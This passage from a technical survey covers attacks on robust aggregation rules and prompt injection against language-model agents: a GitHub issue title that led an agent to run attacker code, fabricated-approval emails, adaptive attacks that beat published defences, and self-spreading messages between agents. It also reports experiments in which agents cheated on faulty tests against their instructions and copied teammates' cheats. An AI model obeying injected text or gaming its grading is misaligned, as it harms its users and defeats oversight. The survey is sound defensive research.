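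Attackers can target Krum by all sending the same small vector that points against the honest average. Suppose five honest gradients are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, again with an average of 0.1, and two bad workers both send −0.05. Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. Each bad gradient is at distance zero from the other, which helps lower its score to 0.025. The best honest score is 0.045, for −0.1, so Krum selects −0.05. A search for outliers wouldn't find this value because it is well inside the honest range. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover this case because the honest gradients vary more than it allows.

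Momentum and larger batches help by reducing the spread of honest members' reports. Centred clipping instead limits each member's influence on the result. The server keeps a reference value, usually its last result, and caps each report's difference from it at a fixed amount. It then averages the capped differences and adds the average to the reference. With a reference of 10 and a limit of 2, temperature reports of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1,000 contribute −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the result is 10.4, where plain averaging gives 208. An attacker can still push in the same direction every round, and a limit tight enough to stop this also slows learning from honest members.

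W-MSR has a similar gap. In LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation, one malicious node among 14 couldn't push the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1, but it could lead them to any value within that range by holding its own value there. If honest sensors disagree widely, the attacker has a wide range of values to choose from.

### Fake identities and changing links

All of these rules depend on counting members, and in an open system an attacker may be able to create fake ones, which is called a Sybil attack. If 20 honest cars use a trimmed mean that removes three reports from each end, one computer posing as four cars can get a false report into the average. If it poses as 21 cars, it has a majority, and no rule that treats all members alike can protect the honest cars.

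Defences against this have to come from outside the aggregation rule. An authority can issue one certificate per vehicle, but this brings back a central party that everyone must trust. The system can instead require substantial resources for each identity, but an attacker with enough resources can still create many. Neither defence helps if someone breaks into a car that has a genuine certificate. The limit $F$ is thus a guess about the attacker made before deployment, much like $\varepsilon$. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia et al., 2021) calls it idealistic to rely on known adversaries and bounded disturbances in teams of robots.

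LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR still brings honest agents to agreement when links change, as long as the network is sufficiently robust at recurring moments, with a limit on the gap between them. When they removed about half of the links in nine out of every ten steps, the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly. An $(r,s)$-robust network also stays $(r,s)$-robust when a new agent joins, provided that agent listens to at least $r+s-1$ existing members, which is three for protection against one malicious agent.

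Moving agents may not meet these conditions, however. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that robots with too few neighbours can delete every value they receive and so never agree, even if all are honest. Deployed systems can also fall short. *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (2026) finds that common defaults, such as Bitcoin's eight links per node, are ill-suited to classical Byzantine agreement protocols. In one of its small examples, two compromised nodes keep a message from reaching more than two honest ones, but agreement needs five.

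The time it takes to agree matters too when neighbours come and go. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) shows that the share of bad nodes a network can be sure to withstand depends both on how well honest nodes have mixed their values and on how far false ones have already spread. *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026) models how trimming slows agreement as the bad share $f$ approaches the breakdown point $f_{\max}$. Any two honest agents then have fewer honest neighbours in common after trimming, and the guaranteed factor by which disagreement shrinks per round is

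$$1-a\Big(1-\frac{f}{f_{\max}}\Big),$$

where $a$ depends on the weights and the number of shared neighbours. With $a=0.2$, disagreement halves in about three rounds when nobody is bad and in about 34 when the bad share is at 90% of the breakdown point. Cars at a junction may have driven apart by then.

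## Adversarial training of language-model agents

Robust aggregation compares several reports about the same thing, but a language-model agent often has only one document to rely on, such as a supplier's email or a bug report. An attacker may have written part of that document.

### Prompt injection and the missing norm

Prompt injection is text, placed in material that a language model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, recount a real case in which an attacker opened an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub with a specially written title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. The user in such a case is honest, and the attacker controls only some of what the agent reads. (In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something forbidden.)

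The min-max objective carries over to this problem in form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(u,d)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal A} L\big(f_\theta(u,\,d\oplus a),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's instruction, $d$ is the data the agent reads, $d\oplus a$ is the data with the attacker's text $a$ inserted, and $y$ is the right response to $u$ and $d$. The perturbation set $\mathcal A$ is hard to choose because researchers have no agreed norm for text.

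Counting changed characters doesn't measure how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" changes four characters, including a space, and reverses the meaning, while a careful paraphrase can change nearly every character and keep the meaning. A ten-character limit would therefore allow the harmful edit and forbid the harmless one. Closeness in topic is no better a measure. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, the user asks a medical agent for a diagnosis, and the injected text stays on the same topic but asks for a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

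The set is also enormous: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a 20-token passage can take $10^{100}$ forms. Most are gibberish, but a short, fluent one may be enough to make an agent redirect a payment. PGD's small steps and clipping have no direct counterpart, because tokens are discrete and there is no boundary to clip to.

A second assumption, that the right answer is the same everywhere in the set, also fails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an emailed travel refund request that says the department head has approved it. The agent should probably process the refund if this is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false. An agent that had learned to ignore every such sentence would wrongly delay honest requests.

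Most defences avoid both problems by separating inputs according to their source. The system labels some inputs as trusted and the rest as data, and the model learns never to follow instructions in the data. The attacker may then write anything, but only in the data.

### Preference training on injected examples

StruQ, an early defence of this kind, gives untrusted data its own message type, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instruction. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign add preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Chen and colleagues describe the Meta-SecAlign recipe:

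1. Take an ordinary training example with an instruction and some data. Insert the instruction from another, randomly chosen example at the start or end of the data.
2. Have the undefended model answer the original example. This is the preferred response, $y_w$.
3. Have it answer the inserted instruction. This is the rejected response, $y_l$.
4. Train the model to prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ when it sees the injected input.

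The recipe needs no human labels. Its loss, known as direct preference optimisation or DPO, is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the margin is

$$m_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities assigned by the model in training and the undefended model, and $x'$ is the injected input. The loss falls as training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, compared with the undefended model. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may move from the undefended one.

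Meta-SecAlign reports an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contain injections. But its training recipe fixes the attacks in advance, with no inner maximisation to adapt each attack to the current model.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

The benchmark was also a static evaluation, which runs a fixed list of known attack texts against a defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker responds to the defence and keeps trying until something works or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive evaluations of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

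| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attack examples | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
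| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a Google product, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Static attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues caution that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because they tested each defence on its own benchmark. They also gave their attackers a great deal of computation and access to the filters' confidence scores, so the rates in the table are for a determined and well-equipped attacker.

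Weaker attackers still do much better than static tests suggest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that has a small budget, doesn't know which defence is in place, and sees only whether an injection worked. PIGuard blocked all the static attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, remained effective against AutoDojo.

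Attacks can succeed more often than an automated search suggests. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. As with PGD, a better automated search might find more attacks, and searches over text are much less reliable than PGD is for images.

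Some of the apparent robustness comes from how the benchmark attacks are written. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo injections so that the harmful step came later in a plausible sequence of work. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the target tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a model that checks an agent's steps.

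Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to the early history of image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed against adaptive ones. Searching for new attacks against the current model at every training step worked for images, at least for the kinds of attack used in training.

### Searching for attacks during training

SecPO applies that lesson to prompt injection. For each training example, an automated search tries 240 versions of the injection against the current model and keeps the most effective one. Over the 19,157 examples, that comes to about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips.

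Chen and colleagues also change the loss. DPO compares the model in training with the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour the defence is meant to remove. They would like to compare it with an ideal model that answers an injected input exactly as the undefended model answers the clean one. No such model exists, but during training its output probabilities are easy to get, because the clean input is available. So they replace $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')$ with $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$, where $x$ is the clean input. The new margin is

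$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=m_{\text{DPO}}-\beta\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ measures how far the injection moved the undefended model from the preferred response towards the rejected one, in log-odds. Each example's gradient has a weight proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and an injection shifted the undefended model by $\Delta=40$. Once $m_{\text{DPO}}$ reaches 4, DPO gives the example a weight of about 0.018, so it has little further effect on training. SecPO's margin is still 0, so its weight is 0.5, about 28 times as much. SecPO therefore trains more on the injections that most easily hijacked the undefended model.

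Chen and colleagues tested the result with three attacks they had left out of training. Genetic and TAP are automated searches with up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith trains an attacker model that gets ten attempts. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Model and held-out attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Attack search, DPO loss | Attack search, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
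| Llama 3.1 8B, Genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, Genetic | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The larger model, Qwen, trained on the injections already found against Llama, which took seven hours on eight chips. Those attacks had not been adapted to Qwen, and with the DPO loss, training on them protected Qwen less well against the two searches than it protected Llama. The SecPO loss closed most of that gap.

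Adversarial training barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. Average scores on six benchmarks of general ability rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. Qwen also completed as many tasks as before on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads. Adversarially trained image classifiers, by contrast, lose several points of clean accuracy.

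It is harder to judge how far the protection extends beyond the training attacks. Genetic and TAP belong to the same broad family as the training search, so they may not differ much from it. Two other tests differed more from the training conditions. The first used multi-step agent tasks, which were absent from training. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the Genetic attack succeeded 7 times against SecPO's Qwen model and 63 times against Meta-SecAlign's. The second used injections written into images, whereas the training injections were all text. These attacks failed against SecPO on every goal tested, even with 1,600 attempts, but succeeded 77–100% of the time against the undefended and Meta-SecAlign models.

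Chen and colleagues examined 140 attacks that succeeded against SecPO on DTaP, a large set of realistic agent tasks where the attack success rate was 7.6%. The injections often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 cases the agent also finished that task, so a user who checked only whether it was done would not have noticed the attack. Successful AgentDojo attacks cost an average of $34.90 each against SecPO, compared with $5.92 against the undefended model, though neither sum would deter a serious attacker.

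Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved. In their experiments, they assumed that the system correctly labels what is trusted, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also concludes that prompt injection is not solved, based on tests in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker.

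### Attackers and defenders that train together

In SecPO, only the defender learns, and the search starts afresh for each example. CODEL instead keeps a record of what has worked. In each of ten rounds, an automated prober looks for injections that still succeed against the current agent, which then trains on them. The prober favours injections whose harmful effect comes several steps after the agent reads them, because defences trained on blunt commands tend to miss these.

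An agent can avoid every injection by refusing to do anything, so Yang and colleagues score each step separately on safety and progress. The agent gains 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. It gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses the attack and advances the task therefore gets 3.2 points, while one that refuses and wastes the step gets −0.5. The training algorithm rescales each score before adding them, so the large penalty for carrying out an attack matters less than it would in the raw scores, but the agent still has to refuse attacks and advance the task to score well.

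The table gives AgentDojo results for two small models.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CODEL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 18.9% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 45.6% | 61.0% |
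| Llama 3.1 8B, CODEL | 5.1% | 81.9% | 79.7% |

CODEL's main advantage is that its agent completes more tasks. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign let fewer attacks through, but its agent finished barely more than half as many tasks without attacks. Chen and colleagues found almost no such loss for Meta-SecAlign on their larger Qwen model (89.7% without the defence and 87.6% with it), so how much a defence reduces task completion may depend heavily on the model it protects.

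Yang and colleagues also froze one side at a time. When the agent stayed fixed, the prober's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the prober does learn. When the attacks stayed fixed, the agent cut their success rate from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. When both sides kept learning, the rate ended at 3.2%. In the final evaluation, however, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks, compared with 4.2% against the agent whose prober kept learning.

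Three further tests used attacks from outside CODEL's training. Attacks on CODEL succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, another adaptive suite, compared with 18.9% and about 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. Both suites build on AgentDojo, where CODEL had trained, so they tested new attacks in a familiar environment. AutoDojo's attack budget is also small, which makes 8.1% easier to achieve than SecPO's 7 in 80 after 800 attempts. The third test, LatentDojo, consists of attacks that CODEL's prober had found against a frozen agent. CODEL did best on it, but the same prober supplied its training attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how CODEL would handle attacks from other sources.

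OpenAI has built an attacker of this type on a larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns through self-play and is meant to work against any target model. Its stated goals include producing varied attacks even for a single objective and using only what a real attacker could control. Chen and colleagues point out that companies keep their recipes for production-scale adversarial training proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of a commercial model's resistance comes from this training and how much from the filters and other defences around it.

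### Duplicated attacks in training data

Training on more attacks doesn't always make an agent safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who built a training system called PIPETTE. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

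The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three new attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11.

Their explanation is that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick on task after task with different wording. Suppose technique $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the collection and the model's average loss on it is $\bar L_k$. Training then minimises

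$$\sum_k w_k\,\bar L_k,$$

while a real attacker will look for the technique with the largest $\bar L_k$. Take a collection of 7,000 attacks in which 6,860 use one technique and seven others have 20 each. A collection of 4,000 spread evenly over the same eight techniques has 500 of each. It is much smaller, but it gives the seven neglected techniques 25 times as many examples. Duplicates make the average look good without closing the gaps that the attacker will use.

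The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be partly due to chance, and the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. By their own measure, the coverage of both collections grew little after the early part of training.

In a cleaner comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a model twice with another defence, SecOPD. The two training sets had the same examples and differed only in their injections, which were simple in one set and came from SecPO's search in the other. The 800-attempt Genetic attack had a success rate of 86.7% after training on the simple injections and 34.4% after training on the stronger ones. This test doesn't isolate variety, because the searched injections were stronger as well as different, but it shows that the content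 of the attacks can matter a great deal even when their number is fixed.

It is hard to train an automated attacker to vary its methods. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already rewarded an attacker for differences in style. PISmith and RL-Hammer also check for variety, but their checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for a working attack that uses a new technique.

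That requires a good list of techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which also treats variety of technique as a goal, points out that the categories in existing lists, including NIST's, overlap. A list also can't include techniques that nobody has thought of, so it shares some of the weakness of a list of image perturbations. Strong attackers may not depend much on known techniques. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a ready-made database of attack strategies helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one.

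Agents trained with PIPETTE were fairly robust. Attackers with around 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, and one hardened model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86% before training. PIPETTE also trains agents to check whether each action serves the user's request, so these results can't be attributed to variety alone.

Attackers don't always narrow their methods as they learn. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) set a variety score of 0.75 in advance as the threshold for a reduction. At one check, the attacker's success rate on the first try had risen from 4% to 42%, but its variety score was 1.08, well above the threshold. Repetition may therefore depend on the tool and its rewards, in which case developers can reduce it.

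### Whether injection can be eliminated

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training can't remove the problem entirely, because the danger often comes from a false claim rather than a command. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which either claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply or only invites a reply. The user has asked only for a summary, so the assistant should send nothing in either case.

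Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with SecAlign to resist injected commands made it worse in two ways that ordinary capability benchmarks wouldn't reveal. It became worse at keeping to what the user had authorised, sending an email 88.2% of the time with a claim of permission and 85.1% without, compared with 54.0% and 49.8% for the undefended model. When the user asked for suspicious content to be flagged, the SecAlign version flagged 54.6% of a set of human-written injections, while the undefended model flagged 89.8%.

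In an adaptive test on 150 scenarios, the attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of them, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most of the attacker's successful emails contained fabricated evidence that the user had given permission. The best ones also worked without changes on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The conditions favoured the attacker in one respect, because the assistant's instructions told it to send emails without asking the user when it judged this appropriate. Asking the user is one of the remedies that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose.

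Their formal argument considers two situations that look identical to the agent. In the first, the department head really has approved the refund. In the second, an attacker has made up the approval, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Because the agent observes the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability $p$ in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is $p$ and its chance of blocking the legitimate request is $1-p$, so

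$$p+(1-p)=1,$$

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of 1/2 or more. More training can change $p$ but not the sum.

The proof is trivially correct, so the theorem's importance depends on how often such pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't establish that they exist in every deployment. They support the word "always" in their title with an informal argument that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

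The theorem also gives no weight to how serious each error is. Suppose a share $q$ of such approvals is false, acting on a false one costs $C_a$, and blocking a true one costs $C_b$. Acting is worthwhile only if $qC_a<(1-q)C_b$. If one approval in 1,000 is false, a wrong payment costs $10,000 and a delay costs $5, the two sides are 10 and about 5, so the agent should hold the payment. If a wrong payment costs only $100, it should pay. Either policy makes errors, but the expected loss is at most about $5 per request. (Attackers can raise $q$ by sending more false approvals once they see that the agent pays.)

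The argument would fail in a deployment where the agent could tell the two situations apart. If the department head signs approvals cryptographically and the attacker can't forge or steal the signature, the agent no longer observes the same thing in both cases, so the theorem doesn't apply. A quick question to the user can also distinguish the cases. To refute the general claim, a defender would need such a check for every consequential action, and the agent would have to remain worth using with those checks in place. Systems that limit an agent's permissions, such as CaMeL, are designed to provide a similar safeguard from outside the model.

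Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results suggest that many of the current failures are avoidable. In one test, a colleague's email contained an authorised request and an unauthorised one. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases, but never after the user had stated that outside communication needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the same statement cut the rate from 65% to 12%. Examples of legitimate requests also reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out requests beyond its remit, from 29.9% to 7.0%. Similarly, Ma and colleagues find that injections succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever the content calls for.

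SecPO's low attack success rates are consistent with the theorem because the two papers define the problem differently. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent should never take instructions from untrusted data, which rules out the ambiguous pairs. A harder goal, which they regard as still open, is to follow an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the user's request. A purchasing agent that deals with suppliers' agents needs this ability, since nearly everything it has to act on comes from someone other than the user.

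## How failures add up and spread between agents

Adversarial training lowers the chance that a single agent fails. Suppose it brings that chance down to 1% a day for each of 100 agents, and the agents fail independently. The chance that at least one of them fails on a given day is then

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Cutting each agent's failure rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but with 1,000 such agents it rises to 63% again. How much that matters depends on whether the agents share a weakness and whether one failed agent can cause others to fail.

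### Shared models and correlated failures

Agents that run the same model rarely fail independently, because an attack that works on one often works on the rest. The table compares three sets of 100 agents, in which each agent fails on 1% of days. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that agents with the same model always fail together.

| Models in use | Chance that any agent fails | Agents lost when that happens |
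|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated models | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten models, ten agents on each | 9.6% | Usually ten |
| One model | 1% | 100 |

The average number of failures is one a day in every row. Sharing a model makes days with failures rarer but causes many more failures on those days, and robust aggregation works poorly when many agents fail at once. In a group of 20 agents, the W-MSR rule can tolerate at most six Byzantine members. The chance of seven or more failing together is less than one in a billion if each fails independently 1% of the time, but 1% if they all run the same model.

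Using different models helps less than the table suggests, since attacks often transfer between them, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails did.

Agents can also share a weakness through their tools. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025, revised April 2026) gives the example of a tool server whose malicious tool descriptions compromise every agent that connects to it. The survey finds no evaluation framework that covers correlated failures among agents that share a model provider. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal these correlations, because all three rows of the table give the same result for a single agent.

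### A simple contagion model

A compromised agent may compromise others by sending them messages, for example ones that contain a prompt injection. If it makes $c$ contacts before someone stops it, and each contact has a probability $p$ of transmitting the attack, then it compromises on average

$$R=c\,p$$

other agents. Epidemiologists call $R$ the reproduction number. An outbreak can keep growing if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

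| Contacts while compromised | Chance of transmission | $R$ | Average course of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2 | Doubles each generation, with about 1,000 new cases in the tenth |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | Ends after about five agents in total |
| 50 | 4% | 2 | Doubles each generation again |

Adversarial training can therefore contain an outbreak without making any agent immune. In the second row, reducing $p$ from 10% to 4% is enough. But training doesn't control $c$, which depends on how operators connect the agents and how quickly they notice a problem. If they later give each agent 50 contacts, the same training will no longer contain the outbreak.

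Results for prompt injection allow a rough estimate of $R$. Attacks on CODEL's Qwen model succeeded 36.4% of the time before training and 4.2% after. If each contact transmitted an attack at those rates, training would reduce $R$ from 7.3 to 0.84 with 20 contacts, but with 50 contacts $R$ would still be 2.1 after training. The true $R$ could be lower, because these attacks only had to hijack one agent, while an attack that spreads must also make that agent send it on.

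The average number of contacts can be misleading. Suppose 95% of agents have 10 contacts and the other 5% have 210, so the average is still 20. Just over half of all contacts lead to one of the highly connected agents. A newly compromised agent therefore has 115 contacts on average, and with $p=4\%$, $R$ is 4.6 instead of 0.8. Tightly knit groups lower $R$, because many of a compromised agent's contacts are already compromised.

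Outbreaks can also die out by chance, especially at the start. With 20 contacts and 10% transmission, about 18% do so even though $R$ is 2. A few harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

Hardening some agents also protects the others. If a share $s$ of the agents, spread evenly through the network, can't be compromised, $R$ falls to $(1-s)cp$. An outbreak with $R=2$ before hardening stops growing once half of the agents are immune, while one with $R=10$ requires nine in ten. In an open system, each owner decides separately whether to pay for hardening. Schroeder de Witt points out that an owner who invests in security bears the full cost while most of the benefit goes to others, so owners will tend to invest too little.

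### Measured spread among language-model agents

In early experiments, failures spread rapidly between agents. *Agent Smith* (2024) studied images that jailbreak agents that process both text and images. According to Schroeder de Witt's summary, a single image could reach up to a million agents, with the number of steps growing only logarithmically with the population. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps.

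Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that text alone can spread in the same way. Their malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labelling messages from other agents, combined with existing safeguards, reduced the spread considerably.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. An automated search found messages that spread well. In one test, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them tried to convert the others through direct messages. An agent counted as converted only if its memory file at the end clearly advocated the idea.

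The shape of the network made a large difference. When the first agent could write to all the others, harmful ideas spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. When it could write to only one agent, which could write to the rest, few agents adopted the idea because it usually failed to spread beyond that one agent. The researchers had selected these messages in the fully connected network, so messages selected for longer chains might have spread further.

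A second test measured transmission over many steps. Two agents met briefly, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an instruction survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. For messages that asked for a specific action, agents that had saved them in the file that loads into their own instructions passed them on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved them elsewhere. The first group made up 88% of the total, so the overall rate was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that spread tends to be exponential when each agent meets more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the chance of passing the message on in a meeting. At the overall rate, two or three meetings per agent would be enough to sustain the spread. With 20 meetings, $R$, the average number of agents to which each agent passes the message, would be 10.

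That rate is for the most successful messages from the search, and other conditions lowered it:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. It refused to pass the message on even when the researchers had placed it in the agent's own instructions.
- Agents with a task to do often forgot to spread the message.
- Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.
- A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave nearly total protection, and a new search against warned agents failed to get around it.

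Resistance to one kind of message didn't guarantee resistance to another. GPT-5.4 was immune to the most harmful ideology in the coding test but about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for an action. Messages also changed as agents retold them, and in some chains the original ideology faded while the message kept spreading just as well. A defence trained on the attacker's original text would therefore also face versions that no attacker had written.

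Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and their search found no message that spread there by persuasion alone. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence of very successful spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

None of these experiments compared adversarially trained agents with untrained ones, so we can still only infer from single-agent results whether such training lowers $R$ in practice. Changes to the system around the model can also lower attack success rates. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

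### Cheating learned from teammates

Harmful behaviour can also spread without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents, mostly running gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

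In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The next table shows the cheating rate by number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
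| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traces a similar gap in an earlier experiment to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence and had no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated.

A shared record also exposes many agents to a cheat at once. In a team of 16, the other 15 agents can see an accepted cheat. At gpt-4.1's rates, about 13 of them would cheat, compared with one or two if the record contained no cheat.

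Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat appeared in the record without a label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached 12%. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated.

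Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and those with none cheated 2% of the time. But some of the cheating had other sources. In the first round 11% of agents cheated, and the planted cheater can't have directly caused most of that because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 ordinary agents. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which suggests one explanation. The network results therefore don't give a clean estimate of $R$. The evidence that agents copy cheats is stronger in the team experiments, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

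Cheating spread somewhat further through random links than through clustered ones (34% versus 26%), as the contagion model predicts, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference is real.

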